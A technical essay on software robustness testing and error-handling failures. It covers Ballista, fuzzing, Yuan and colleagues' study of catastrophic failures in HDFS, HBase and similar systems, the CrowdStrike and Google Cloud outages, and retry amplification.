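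Three systems are too few to settle the question for all software. The overhead should be largest for tiny functions that a program calls constantly, since a check may take as long as the work itself. But an overhead of 2% makes it hard to argue that checking is too slow in general. An application that can't tolerate even that could keep an unchecked version of the few functions where speed matters.

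This kind of hardening requires the source code, which buyers of commercial software rarely have. For them, the Ballista team planned a tool that would test a component for inputs that made it fail and automatically generate a wrapper to filter them out. According to Dizard, the wrapper would also warn the software managing the application that a crash was possible. Such a wrapper can block only the inputs that the tests have identified as dangerous, whereas a check inside the function can detect the underlying problem, such as an address the program is not allowed to write to.

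The argument that bad inputs are the caller's fault also assumes that developers know which checks they have left out. DeVale and Koopman asked three professional development groups to estimate how robust their own software was. Two groups' estimates were somewhat accurate, and the third's were further from the measurements. The sample is small, but it suggests that some missing checks are oversights rather than design decisions.

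#### Whether the bad value can arrive

A developer can still reply that nothing in the finished product ever passes the bad value. A function deep inside a program may be safe without a check because every caller has already checked the value. Ballista can't rule this out because it tests the function alone.

Koopman later worked on a method that can. *Robustness Inside Out Testing* (Katz, Zizyte and colleagues, 2020) describes how to start with a bug in a small unit of a program and work outward, looking for an input at an external interface that triggers it. In a demonstration on a real system, the method found a bug that existing techniques would have missed. If testers find an external input that triggers the bug, the developer can no longer dismiss the bad argument as hypothetical. If they don't, the developer's reply may be correct, although the next programmer to call the function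 may not know about the unwritten rule.

### What the tests leave out

Ballista can only try the values on its lists, and Kropp and colleagues acknowledged that these covered a small part of all possible exceptional conditions. Microsoft's *STOP Message Occurs Calling GetThreadContext/SetThreadContext*, a support notice for Windows NT 4.0, describes a crash that only certain values caused. If a program gave these two functions, which read and change a thread's saved state, certain bad addresses in the range reserved for the operating system, the computer stopped with a blue screen. Windows caught almost all bad addresses in that range, so a tester who tried only one or two could easily have missed the problem. Shelton and colleagues saw no crashes on NT, but this meant only that none of their chosen values had crashed the functions they tested.

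The listed values may also differ from those that real bugs produce. A null pointer is a common mistake, but a faulty module might instead pass a valid pointer to the wrong record, or a length that was correct a moment earlier. Simple checks will accept these values, so a system could do well on Ballista's lists and still handle such mistakes badly.

Each Ballista test makes a single call. Constructors partly make up for this by putting the system in a state that would otherwise take several calls to reach. For example, a constructor can open a file and then delete it before the test begins. However, no list of test values can cover failures that build up over many calls, as when a function leaks a little memory each time and fails on the ten-thousandth call, or failures that occur only when two threads call the same function at the wrong moment. Ballista found the delayed crash on Digital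 Unix 3.2 only because it happened to run the relevant tests one after another.

The definition of robustness also includes stressful conditions, such as a full disk or an overloaded processor, but Ballista varied the inputs, not the load. The researchers could reproduce failures on both busy and idle machines, which suggests that most of these failures had little to do with load.

The results do not predict how often a system fails in ordinary use, and Kropp and colleagues never intended them to. An AIX machine with a failure rate of 9.99% in the tests does not fail on a tenth of its everyday calls. A well-tested program may run for years without passing an exceptional value, and so never trigger these failures. Tests of individual functions also don't account for any safeguards in a larger system, such as a monitor that restarts crashed programs.

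### Random inputs and later uses

Researchers at the University of Wisconsin had instead used fuzzing, which feeds random input to whole programs. *Robustness testing*, an online overview last updated in 2013, reports that their first experiment, in 1990, crashed about 40% of the Unix programs tested, and that many of the errors were still there five years later. According to *An Empirical Study of the Robustness of MacOS Applications Using Random Testing*, the 1995 tests crashed between 15% and 43% of the command-line tools on commercial systems, but only 6% of the GNU tools and 9% of those supplied with Linux. Ballista did not find the same advantage for free software. Linux had the third-lowest failure rate of the ten systems, but FreeBSD and NetBSD were among the worst. The two methods tested different code, since fuzzing ran finished tools and Ballista called the functions underneath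 them. Fuzzing needs no lists of test values and can find values that nobody would have thought of. It is poorly suited to calls like `write`, because a random number is rarely a valid file handle and the call usually fails at the first check. All the `write` failures on QNX in 1997 required a handle that passed this check. Later fuzzers for operating systems therefore also use information about argument types, then vary the values at random.

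Testers later applied Ballista's approach to other software. *Robustness testing* describes JCrasher, which reads compiled Java code and generates robustness tests in the format Java programmers already use for tests. *A Black Box Tool for Robustness Testing of REST Services* (Laranjeiro, Agnelo and Bernardino, 2021) presents a tool for testing services that programs call over the web. A group that included Koopman adapted robustness testing to robots.

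Other researchers measured more than crashes and hangs. In *Benchmarking The Dependability of Windows NT4, 2000 and XP*, Kalakech, Kanoun and colleagues subjected three Windows versions to faulty behavior by applications. The versions were about equally robust, but they differed noticeably in how quickly they reacted and restarted. An operator choosing between them would therefore have learned more from restart times than from failure rates. Restart times also depended heavily on whether the application had hung or aborted.

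## How often does faulty error handling cause catastrophic failures in distributed systems?

Ballista showed which functions mishandle bad inputs, but not how often such mistakes bring down systems in real use. Yuan and colleagues instead started with failures that users had reported and traced each one back through the code to find the initial fault and how the software had handled the resulting errors.

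The study covered five open-source systems that many internet services build on. HDFS stores files across many machines, and Hadoop MapReduce runs calculations on large data sets. HBase and Cassandra are distributed databases, and Redis keeps data in memory for fast access. Redis is written in C, and the other four are written in Java.

### How the researchers chose the failures

Each project has an issue tracker, where users and developers file a ticket for each problem. Yuan and colleagues kept only high-priority tickets (Blocker, Critical or Major), and only those from 2010 or later, to avoid bugs from a system's early years. They also dropped tickets reported by the developer responsible for fixing them, since those bugs had probably come up in testing. They then randomly sampled about 40 of the remaining tickets for each system.

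| System | Reported failures | Sampled | Catastrophic | Catastrophic share of sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 3,923 | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| HBase | 5,804 | 41 | 21 | 51% |
| HDFS | 2,828 | 41 | 9 | 22% |
| MapReduce | 3,469 | 38 | 8 | 21% |
| Redis | 1,192 | 38 | 8 | 21% |
| Total | 17,216 | 198 | 48 | 24% |

In *An Analysis of Production Failures in Distributed Data-intensive Systems*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues had two inspectors investigate each failure separately, using the same written classification method, and then agree on a result. The inspectors read the ticket, the discussion between users and developers, the logs, the source code and the patch. The team also reproduced 73 of the failures. They published a diagnosis of each failure, including its root cause, symptoms and fix, so other researchers can check the classifications.

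The researchers left out discussion forums, where users tend to report configuration mistakes, because the records there are less rigorous. They therefore drew no conclusions about how common each type of initial fault is. *Paper review*, a blog post about the study, points out that the paper is mainly about the error handling that led to failures rather than root causes.

Errors that a system handles correctly don't produce tickets. A cluster might recover from thousands of broken disks and mishandle one, and only that one could enter the sample. Yuan and colleagues' study can therefore estimate what share of outages involved a faulty handler, but not how often a faulty handler leads to an outage. They acknowledged this skew and cited the systems' long uptimes as evidence that many errors are handled well.

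### What counts as catastrophic

The study defined a catastrophic failure as one in which all or most users lost normal access. This included outages and hangs of a whole cluster and the loss of all or most of the users' data. Of the 48 catastrophic failures, 19 involved actual or potential data loss, 17 an unexpected termination and 9 a hang. Two were severe slowdowns and one was an incorrect result.

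A Catastrophic failure on the CRASH scale may not meet this definition. If a bad call crashes the operating system on one HDFS machine, users may notice nothing, because other machines normally hold copies of the same files. A failure can also meet this definition without being Catastrophic on the CRASH scale. In one of the HDFS failures described below, the storage program on each machine exited, but the operating systems kept running.

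Yuan and colleagues assumed that operators had switched on each system's failover features. They therefore classed the failure of a cluster's main node as ordinary rather than catastrophic, even if there was no standby and all users probably lost access.

The definition of a catastrophic failure is based on access, so it excludes most failures that produce wrong answers. Incorrect results were the main symptom in 44 of the 198 failures, and only one of these 44 was catastrophic. Such failures resemble the Silent class of the CRASH scale, and many of them may involve errors that no component signaled. The definition may therefore select for failures in which a component explicitly signaled an error that a handler could then mishandle.

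### What went wrong in the 48 failures

In 44 of the 48 catastrophic failures (92%), the software signaled an error that need not have been fatal, then handled it incorrectly. The counts below are the whole numbers that fit the paper's percentages.

| What went wrong | Share | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| The handler ignored the error or only logged it | 25% | 12 |
| The handler caught too many kinds of exception and shut the system down | 8% | 4 |
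| The handler contained a "TODO" or "FIXME" comment | 2% | 1 |
| The handler had a system-specific mistake that running it once would expose | 23% | 11 |
| The handling logic had a complex bug | 34% | 16 |
| Error handling was not at fault | 8% | 4 |

The first three rows, 35% in total, cover what Yuan and colleagues called trivial mistakes. A reviewer could spot these without knowing how the system works.

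#### A region split in HBase

HBase divides each table into regions. When a region grows past a certain size, HBase splits it. In one failure, HBase first removed the old region from its list of regions and then attempted the split, roughly like this:

```
removeFromList(region);
try {
    split(region);
} catch (Exception e) {
    LOG.error("split failed");
}
```

An unreliable file system caused a null-pointer exception during a region split. The catch block logged the error and the program continued. By then the old region was no longer on the list and the new regions did not exist, so the data was lost. The developers fixed the bug by making the handler retry the split.

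The researchers counted a handler that only writes to the log as ignoring the error. In 11 of the 12 failures of this type, the handler had logged the error, but an operator might not have noticed the message in time. Even when the team reproduced failures with as little activity as possible, the median failure produced 824 log messages.

#### A shutdown of every HDFS datanode

An HDFS cluster has a namenode, which keeps track of where each file is, and many datanodes, which store the files in pieces called blocks. Each datanode has to register with the namenode. If the two run incompatible versions, the datanode is supposed to exit. The code looked like this:

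```
try {
    namenode.registerDatanode();
} catch (Throwable t) {
    System.exit(-1);
}
```

`Throwable` covers every Java exception, not just the one for a version mismatch. When a glitch in the namenode raised a `RemoteException`, the same block caught it and every datanode shut down. The developers added a separate catch block that retries after a `RemoteException`. Yuan and colleagues still considered keeping the broad catch block bad practice, because a later change could introduce another harmless exception that it would catch.

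As on Ariane 5, identical units followed the same shutdown rule in response to the same problem, so the spare copies were no help.

The handler with the "TODO" comment was in MapReduce. It logged a message but did not clean up after a rare restart of the Resource Manager, the component that assigns machines to jobs. Jobs then hung, and one user had to log in to each of a cluster's 4,000 nodes to kill the leftover processes.

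#### A second deletion in HBase

The 11 failures in the fourth row of the table required some knowledge of the system, but the handler was so wrong that it failed whenever it ran. One example involves HBase's master, which assigns regions to servers, and ZooKeeper, a separate service that stores small shared records. While a server is opening a region, a ZooKeeper record marks the region as being opened. The failure happened in this order:

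1. To balance the load, the master moved a region from server A to server B.
2. Server B opened the region, and the master deleted the ZooKeeper record.
3. Server B crashed, and the master assigned the region to server C.
4. Server C opened the region, and the master tried to delete the same record again.
5. The record no longer existed, so the deletion raised an exception. The handler responded by aborting, which took down the entire cluster.

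The master was trying to delete a record that was already gone, so ignoring this exception would probably have been harmless. Crashing servers at random would rarely have exposed the bug, because server B had to crash after the master deleted the record. But a test that made the deletion raise the exception would have exposed it every time. Yuan and colleagues classed such bugs as easily detectable because full statement coverage of the error handlers would have found them.

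#### An HDFS client with corrupt memory

Complex bugs caused 16 failures. In one, a client (a computer that reads files from HDFS) had faulty memory. HDFS keeps several copies of each block, called replicas, and detects damage using checksums, which are numbers calculated from a block's contents. After reading a block, the client recalculates the checksum and compares it with the stored one.

The client's faulty memory garbled the data after it arrived, so the checksums didn't match. The client reported the first replica to the namenode as corrupt, then tried the second and third and reported those too. The namenode then had no replicas listed as valid, so it marked the block as unrecoverable. This happened with almost every block the client read, so one computer's bad memory made intact data unavailable to everyone.

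Each step makes sense if the problem is a damaged disk, but the developers had not considered that the computer reporting the damage might be the faulty one. Yuan and colleagues thought the namenode should have checked whether the replicas really were corrupt.

The paper doesn't identify the ticket, but this example closely matches a problem Wang fixed in *HDFS-1371. One bad node can incorrectly flag many files as corrupt*. Wang changed the client, not the namenode. The client now keeps a list of failed replicas while it tries to read a block. If it finds a readable replica, it reports the failed ones as corrupt. If a block has several replicas and they all fail, the client reports nothing, because the client itself may be at fault. If a block has only one replica and it fails, the client reports it anyway.

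Under this rule, a client can fail to report real damage. One of Wang's tests corrupts all three replicas of a block and checks that the client makes no report. To the client, this damage looks the same as faulty memory, so HDFS has to find it in some other way, such as by having datanodes scan their own blocks. A faulty client can also still cause a false report if a block has only one replica.

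Ma's *NN and DN don't check whether corrupted blocks reported by clients* describes a similar incident in which a client with a memory problem reported every replica of a block as corrupt. Users could still read the block, but to clear the false warning, operators had to switch to another namenode or copy the file, delete the original and copy it back. The namenode did not yet check such reports, according to a comment in its code.

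#### The four exceptions

In three of the four remaining failures, servers wrongly sent fatal exceptions to clients, which correctly shut down in response. In the fourth, a bug turned off caching of network address look-ups, which made the system extremely slow.

### A common misreading

In 92% of the catastrophic failures in the study, the software handled an error wrongly. People often misreport this figure as the share caused by untested error-handling code. Yuan and colleagues considered 58% of the failures, or 28 of the 48, easy to detect. These were the 17 trivial mistakes and the 11 handlers that failed whenever they ran.

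Even for those 28, the researchers inferred a lack of testing from the nature of the bugs, without measuring which handlers the projects' tests had run. This inference is convincing for the 11 handlers that always failed, since any test that reached them should have exposed the problem. It is weaker for handlers that ignored an error. A test could have run the catch block in the region-split example and passed, unless it also checked that the data was still there. The checksum code would also have passed any number of tests with a damaged disk.

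The paper's wording adds to the confusion. Yuan and colleagues wrote in their abstract that "simple testing" of error-handling code could have prevented most of the catastrophic failures. This claim holds only if "testing" includes code review and automatic checks of the source code, the methods they proposed for finding trivial mistakes.

Other summaries contain different errors. Banabic, Carata and colleagues (2015), in *Conference Reports*, attributed 92% of the catastrophic failures to "largely trivial bugs", although trivial mistakes accounted for only 35%. They also wrote that the 48 catastrophic failures were among the 73 failures the team reproduced, rather than among all 198. A reader who wrote to KV, a columnist for the magazine *ACM Queue*, equated 92% with 48 failures instead of 44. KV replied by asking why so many outages came from "a failure to handle" errors.

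In all but one case, a system call in Redis, the programmers had checked for the error but then handled it incorrectly. This matters for testing because a coverage report can show a catch block that no test has ever run. It can't show a missing check, such as the one for a null pointer in the `read` example, because there is no code to count.

### How precise are the percentages?

Yuan and colleagues gave a margin of error of 6.9 percentage points, but this applies to percentages of all 198 failures. The catastrophic failures are a much smaller group. A standard method for small samples, the Wilson interval, gives a 95% confidence interval for a proportion p in a sample of size n:

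```
(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),   with z = 1.96
```

For p = 44/48 and n = 48, the interval is 0.886 ± 0.081, or about 80% to 97%. The true share could be noticeably lower than 92%, but it is very likely a large majority. For the 28 easily detectable failures, the interval is about 44% to 71%. Because that interval extends below 50%, the sample can't confirm the claim in the paper's title that simple testing can prevent most critical failures, although a majority is more likely than not.

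These intervals treat the failures as independent, which they probably aren't. HBase accounts for 21 of the 48, and its developers presumably shared habits and copied code. Even so, the high rate of faulty handling doesn't depend on HBase. The paper doesn't break down the types of faulty handling by system, but the totals give a range. If the four failures without faulty handling were all in other systems, 23 of the 27 failures outside HBase involved it, or 85%. If all four were in HBase, the share elsewhere was 100%.

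The finding that 58% of the failures were easy to detect might depend on HBase. If all 21 HBase failures were easy to detect, only 7 of the other 27 (26%) were. The true split is probably less extreme, but one project's habits could explain much of the 58%.

The researchers drew about 40 failures from each system, which reduced HBase's weight. They sampled 3.2% of the reported failures in Redis but only 0.7% of those in HBase. If each sample is representative of its system, HBase would account for about 62% of all the catastrophic failures, compared with 44% in the sample. The 92% is therefore closer to an average over the five systems than an estimate for all their reported failures combined.

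### Catastrophic failures compared with the rest

Incorrect error handling played a part in 25% of the other 150 failures, or about 38. The following table combines this with the figures for catastrophic failures.

| | Catastrophic | Not catastrophic | Share that became catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty error handling | 44 | about 38 | about 54% |
| No faulty error handling | 4 | about 112 | about 3% |

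In this sample, failures involving faulty error handling were about 16 times as likely to be catastrophic as other failures. Sampling error can't explain a gap this large.

But the ratio may exaggerate the effect. The inspectors knew how each failure had ended when they judged the error handling, so they may have looked harder for a faulty handler after an outage than after a minor failure. Having two inspectors protects against one person's mistakes but not against this bias, because both had read the same ticket. Some faults may also be so disruptive that they trigger many handlers at once, making both an outage and a handling mistake more likely.

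The 54% also applies only to failures that users reported. Many faulty handlers may never run, or may run unnoticed, so the chance that a given faulty handler causes an outage must be much lower.

### Is the result true by definition?

Yuan and colleagues considered the objection that "incorrect error handling" could describe almost any bug, because most of the code in a distributed system is reachable from some error handler. They replied that many of the bugs were visible in the catch blocks themselves, so a reviewer could find the trivial mistakes by reading only those blocks. There are relatively few of them; HDFS, for example, had only 2,652. The comparison with the other 150 failures supports their reply, because the label applied to only 25% of those, far fewer than expected if it fitted almost any bug.

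A stronger version of the objection is that finding faulty recovery behind 92% of outages may do little more than restate what an outage is. Designers build these systems to survive the failure of any component, so if a fault takes down the entire service, some attempt at recovery must have failed. The comparison doesn't answer this objection, because its result is what one would expect if good error handling keeps most failures small. The researchers also excluded failures of main nodes that had no standby, which removed one way for an outage to occur without a handling mistake.

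This objection is partly right, since someone might have guessed from how these systems work alone that the share would be high. But the result isn't true by definition. A service can also go down because no component detected the error, because too many machines broke at once, or because demand was too high. Such failures would not have met the researchers' criterion, which required an explicit signal of a non-fatal error and a wrong response to it. The four exceptions show that outages can happen in other ways.

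Nobody could have predicted from the definition that 12 of the 48 outages would involve handlers that did nothing or only wrote to a log. The 58% is therefore more informative than the 92%, though less precise. The reply about catch blocks also supports the 58% better than it supports the rest of the result, but it doesn't cover the complex bugs. For example, the catch block in the HDFS client reported a bad checksum to the namenode, which would have looked correct to someone reading the code.

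### Reproducing the failures on a few machines

Testers can find most of these failures on a small cluster, although many occurred on large ones. A single node was enough for 37% of all 198 failures, two nodes for 84% and three for 98%. For catastrophic failures, the figures were 43%, 86% and 98%. Only one failure required more than 1,024 nodes. In that case, so many clients connected to Redis at once that they exceeded an operating system limit, a system call returned an error, and the entire cluster hung because Redis did not handle the error properly.

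According to the researchers, a unit test could reproduce 77% of the failures. The share ranged from 87% for MapReduce down to 58% for Redis, whose test framework accepts only command-line commands and can't simulate the failure of a node. The paper uses "unit test" more broadly than the usual sense of a small test of a single function. One of its examples starts three processes as a small HBase cluster, simulates a server that the master can't reach, writes data, and checks whether any of it was lost. None of the failures depended on the contents of users' data.

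A small test can still be hard to think of. Most of the failures (also 77%) required more than one event, although 90% required no more than three. When there were several events, their order mattered in 88% of cases. An HDFS failure that the researchers did not class as catastrophic shows why:

1. A user uploads a block while only one datanode is running. HDFS gives the block version number 100 and puts it in a queue for copying.
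2. The user adds data to the block. The datanode changes the version number to 101, but the queue still has 100.
3. An operator starts a second datanode. The namenode asks the first one to copy version 100, which it no longer has, so it refuses every time.

The block never gets its second copy, so the loss of one disk could destroy it. All three events are routine. The paper lists eight common types of event, including starting a service, writing a file and losing contact with a node. There are 8³ = 512 possible sequences of three, not counting the choice of which block to write or which node to disconnect. Of the failures, 38% required events that normally occur only after a system has run for a long time, and 26% did not occur every time, even with the right events in the right order.

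The researchers also had the advantage of knowing what had gone wrong. They reproduced 73 failures, so for at least 80 of the 153 they considered reproducible by a unit test, they relied on the ticket, the code and the patch. Their figure shows that a small test could have triggered most of the failures, but not that a tester would have thought of the right one beforehand. For the 11 handlers that failed whenever they ran, a tester could have forced the exception and seen what the handler did, without knowing the sequence of events.

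## Does the finding hold for other systems and for recent outages?

Other researchers have counted faulty error handling in a mainframe operating system, cloud platforms and AI services. They found shares of 6% to 36%, far below the 92% that Yuan and colleagues found among catastrophic failures.

The oldest figures concern MVS, IBM's mainframe operating system. Sullivan and Chillarege examined failures in the field between 1986 and 1989. According to Yuan and colleagues' summary, incorrect error recovery caused 21% of these failures and 36% of the high-impact ones.

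*What Bugs Live in the Cloud?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2014) analyzes 3,655 issues that affected real deployments of six cloud systems. Gunawi (2015) attributed 18% of the software issues to error-code handling.

Two studies draw on Microsoft's incident records. *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?*, by Liu, Lu and colleagues, covers six months of high-severity incidents in the Azure cloud in 2018. According to Colyer's (2019) summary, which has the same title, software bugs caused 112 of these incidents, and 31% of the 112 involved a fault that the software failed to detect or handle. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, by Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), covers the services through which Microsoft offers models such as GPT-4. Exception-handling bugs caused 6.3% of the high-severity incidents in those services.

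Two other teams collected only bugs of the relevant kind, so their data can't be used to estimate what share of all bugs are of that kind. Gao, Dou and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study on Crash Recovery Bugs in Large-Scale Distributed Systems*, analyzed 103 bugs that appear when a node crashes and the system tries to recover. Chen, Dou and colleagues, in *Understanding Exception-Related Bugs in Large-Scale Cloud Systems*, analyzed 210 bugs in the use of exceptions.

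| Study | Population | What counted as an error-handling fault | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan and Chillarege | Field failures of IBM's MVS, 1986–1989 | Incorrect error recovery | 21% of all failures, 36% of high-impact ones |
| Yuan and colleagues | 198 user-reported failures in five distributed systems | Wrong handling of a signaled error anywhere in the chain of events | 92% of catastrophic failures, 25% of the rest |
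| Gunawi and colleagues | 3,655 issues in six cloud systems, 2011–2014 | A bug in handling error codes | 18% of software issues |
| Gao and colleagues | 103 crash-recovery bugs in four distributed systems | Every bug, by selection | None |
| Chen, Dou and colleagues | 210 exception-related bugs in six cloud systems | Every bug, by selection | None |
| Liu and colleagues | 112 high-severity Azure incidents caused by software bugs, 2018 | Failure to detect or handle a component's fault | 31% |
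| Chen, Yan and colleagues | High-severity incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services | Exception handling as the main cause | 6.3% |

### What each team counted

The two Microsoft figures are closer than they look because they are shares of different totals. Liu and colleagues left out incidents without a software bug, about 60% of all Azure incidents. Chen, Yan and colleagues kept them, so their 6.3% is a share of all incidents, including those caused by worn-out graphics processors, wrong settings and customers' mistakes. Code bugs caused 21.5% of their incidents, and 6.3 divided by 21.5 is 29%, close to Azure's 31%. As a share of all incidents, the Azure figure is about 12%, because 31% of 112 is about 35 incidents, out of roughly 280.

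Some of this agreement is coincidental, because the categories differ. Colyer reports that in 43% of the Azure group, a component signaled an error that the rest of the software couldn't handle. In another 29% a component hung undetected, and in 17% corrupt data went undetected. Yuan and colleagues required an explicit error signal, so they would not have counted those last two kinds as wrong handling. Only about 15 of the 112 incidents, or 13%, clearly meet their criterion. Where handlers did contribute, their mistakes were familiar: 35% ignored the error report, 35% overreacted, and 30% had bugs of their own, such as infinite loops.

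The two teams must have counted differently, because differences between systems can't explain the gap between 18% and 92%. The six systems that Gunawi and colleagues chose include four of the five from the 2014 study (Cassandra, HBase, HDFS and MapReduce), and the periods overlap. Even when failures of every severity are included, faulty error handling played a part in about 82 of the 198 failures in the 2014 sample, or 41%, more than twice Gunawi's share. In Gunawi's breakdown, error-code handling is one of eight types of software bug, alongside logic errors, data races and hangs, and the eight shares add up to 100%, so a data race in an error handler would probably have been counted under data races.

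The overlap also limits what these studies can show about other systems. Gao and colleagues drew their bugs from Gunawi's collection, and three of their four systems were in the 2014 study. Chen, Dou and colleagues reused four of that study's five systems. Only the Microsoft and IBM studies in the table cover entirely different software.

### Severity

The 2014 study's contrast between catastrophic and other failures has some support elsewhere. On MVS, the share rose from 21% of all failures to 36% of high-impact ones. Gao and colleagues found that 38% of crash-recovery bugs took down one or more nodes, compared with 18% of bugs in the larger collection, but only 11 of the 103 crash-recovery bugs took down a whole cluster. Chen, Dou and colleagues found that 74% of exception-related bugs affected a system's availability or the integrity of its data, but they had no comparison group of other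 bugs.

Neither comparison comes near the jump from 25% to 92%. A likely reason is that few definitions of severity are as strict as the 2014 study's, which requires most users to lose access or data. In the AI services, for example, the main symptom of 49.8% of high-severity incidents was degraded performance, such as a slow programming interface. In another 14.5%, the service returned a bad result without any error, such as gibberish or a content filter's rejection of a harmless prompt. Both kinds of incident were rare among the catastrophic failures in the 2014 study.

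### One cause or a whole chain

Suppose 100 outages all begin with a broken disk, and in 90 of them a faulty handler turns that fault into an outage. A researcher could correctly attribute either none of the outages or 90% of them to error handling, depending on whether they record only the initial fault or follow the whole chain of events.

Gao and colleagues recorded the initial fault. In one of their examples, a node crashes while updating a backup and leaves a corrupt file. The recovery code can't handle the file and throws exceptions, and the system fails. They classified this as incorrect backup, although mishandling of the corrupt file triggered the failure. Chen, Yan and colleagues gave each incident one main category. If a faulty graphics processor produces nonsense and no check catches it, the incident counts as an infrastructure problem.

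Even a single step in a failure can be classified in more than one way. In one of the Azure bugs, a service had answered empty searches with a success code and an empty list. After an update it returned 404, the code for "not found", and its clients broke. Liu and colleagues classified such changes as data-format bugs, which made up 21% of the total. Someone looking for error-handling bugs could instead have blamed the way the clients handled the 404.

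In a case from Chen, Dou and colleagues, HBase tried to get a list of server names from ZooKeeper but couldn't reach it. The handler caught the exception and returned a null pointer instead of the list, and the calling code crashed when it used the pointer. The handler had turned an error signal into an exceptional input for the caller. A robustness tester might have reported a missing null check in the caller, but the developers changed the handler to return an empty list.

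Incident records may also contain too little to reconstruct the chain. Yuan and colleagues could read patches, but engineers ended 56% of the Azure incidents without patching the code, for instance by restarting a process or going back to an older version. *ErrorPrism* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. ByteDance's services add context to an error at every step, then log the result as one line of text that doesn't identify where in the code each part came from. When an error passes between services, the second may receive only a generic network error.

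A low share can also be a sign of good testing. Azure's developers already had a tool that restarted nodes and injected random faults before release, along with fuzzing and checks on network settings. These presumably caught some error-handling bugs that would otherwise have caused incidents. The open-source projects of 2010 to 2014 had fewer such tools, or used them less, though Hadoop had a framework for injecting errors.

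None of these teams repeated the 2014 measurement on other software, which would require tracing every step of a sample of outages and checking the error handling at each step. The 92% figure has therefore been shown only for whole-service failures in five projects. The claim that faulty error handling is more common in severe failures than in mild ones has wider support, from MVS and, less directly, from the crash-recovery bugs.

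### CrowdStrike, July 2024

Operators' reports on single outages often describe the chain of events that statistics leave out. People choose these outages to study because they were large and the operators explained them, so the reports illustrate mechanisms but can't be used to measure how common each one is.

CrowdStrike sells security software. Its sensor, the part that runs on each customer's computer, regularly receives content updates that describe suspicious activity to look for. On 19 July 2024 one of these updates crashed Windows computers around the world.

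According to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the sensor supplied 20 input values for the update's rules to examine, but the program that validated updates before release assumed 21. In simplified form, the sensor did this:

```
for i = 1 to 21
    if rule[i] is not a wildcard
        compare rule[i] with input[i]
```

A wildcard accepts any value, so a rule with a wildcard in its last field never needed the missing input. No test had used a specific value there. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) notes that earlier updates for this feature, introduced in February, had worked as expected. The July update needed the 21st value, and the sensor read past the end of its list. Because the sensor ran as part of the operating system, the bad read stopped the whole machine instead of one program, which is a Catastrophic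 failure on the CRASH scale.

The bad read happened because the sensor didn't check an input. Ballista tested for this kind of fault by passing `write` a length that ran past the end of a buffer. If the sensor had compared the field number with the length of its list, it could have rejected the rule and kept running. No component had signaled an error before the bad read, and no error handler was involved. The validator had approved the update because it relied on the same wrong assumption about the number of fields. Computers with the same sensor received the same file and crashed in the same way, so the failure spread without any further mistake.

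Statement coverage would not have helped much. A test that used a specific value in any of the first 20 fields would have executed the comparison line and passed.

### Google Cloud, June 2025

Service Control is the part of Google Cloud that checks policies and quotas (limits on how much each customer may use). Google's engineers had added a new kind of quota check to it. The account below follows Google's incident report, as quoted by Willison (2025).

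1. The engineers released the new code one region at a time. It would run only after a certain kind of policy change, and none occurred during the release, so the faulty path never ran.
2. On 12 June 2025, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the database. Copies reached every region within seconds.
3. Service Control read the blank fields in each region, tried to use a null pointer and crashed.
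4. It restarted, hit the same problem and crashed again, in a loop.

GitLab, which hosts software projects and relied on Google's cloud, began having problems about five minutes after the policy change. GitLab's *Incident Review* (2025) reports that the incident lasted 2 hours and 56 minutes, with a complete outage of its web-page hosting and high error rates elsewhere.

Google said the change lacked appropriate error handling, but as earlier sections use the terms, this was again a missing input check. No component had flagged the policy as invalid, and the new code had no branch for a blank field. A test with a complete policy would have run the new code, raised its coverage and passed. Finding the bug required a test with a blank field, the sort of value that belongs on a Ballista list.

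The release procedure failed for a different reason. Releasing code region by region limits the damage from a bad program, but the dormant code was already in place when the policy data that triggered it went to every region at once. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* quotes Google as saying that a feature flag, a switch for turning on new code gradually, would have exposed the problem in its staging environment, where engineers test changes before customers get them.

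The events after the first crash were closer to the 2014 pattern. Restarting a crashed program is a form of error handling, and it works well if the cause has gone away. Here the blank fields were still in the database, so every restart led to another crash. According to BestHub's summary of Google's report, the restarting programs also did not wait random intervals before retrying. They all accessed the database holding the policies at the same time and overloaded it.

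The older 2011 failure of Amazon Web Services fits the 2014 pattern more completely, because the software detected the original error and its response did more damage than the error itself. Yuan and colleagues cite this outage, which took down Reddit, Quora and about 70 other sites. A configuration change sent ordinary traffic to a secondary network that couldn't carry it, and nodes began to fail. Nodes that had lost contact with their partners searched for new ones with free space. When they found none, they kept searching with too little delay between attempts, which put more traffic on the network and spread the failure.

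### Retries that multiply load

A retry is one of the simplest error handlers, and often the right one. Developers fixed the HDFS datanode failure by adding one. Chen, Dou and colleagues describe a nearly identical bug in YARN, which assigns a Hadoop cluster's machines to jobs. A node shut itself down because a brief network problem had prevented it from registering, and a retry fixed the bug. In Microsoft's AI services, 19.7% of the high-severity incidents cleared up without intervention, some of them through retries.

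But every retry is also an extra request, and it goes to a service that is already in trouble. Mehan and Saluja (2026), in *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*, calculate how much load this adds. If each attempt fails with probability p, and the caller retries up to n times, the expected number of attempts per request is:

```
1 + p + p² + ... + pⁿ = (1 − pⁿ⁺¹) / (1 − p)
```

The second attempt happens only if the first fails, which has probability p, the third only if the first two fail, and so on. With a failure rate of 50% and up to three retries, each request leads to an average of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 1.875 attempts, so 1,000 requests become 1,875.

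Cloud services usually call other services, which call others in turn. If three such layers each fail half their attempts, the factor applies three times. The 1,000 requests become 1,875 at the first layer, about 3,516 at the second and about 6,592 at the third, or 6.59 times the original load. Mehan and Saluja present this as an upper bound. With a failure rate of 30%, the load is 2.85 times the original.

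The bound assumes problems in every layer at once, but often only one service is failing at first. If three services are stacked above a database and each retries up to three times, the lowest service calls the database up to four times before it reports an error. The middle service can call the lowest one up to four times, and the top service can call the middle one up to four times, so a single user request can cause 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 database calls. The calls stop at the first success, so if each fails independently with probability p, the expected number is (1 − p⁶⁴) / (1 − p).

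| Share of database calls that fail | Calls per request with one retrying service | Calls per request with three |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 3.4 | 10.0 |
| 99% | 3.9 | 47.4 |
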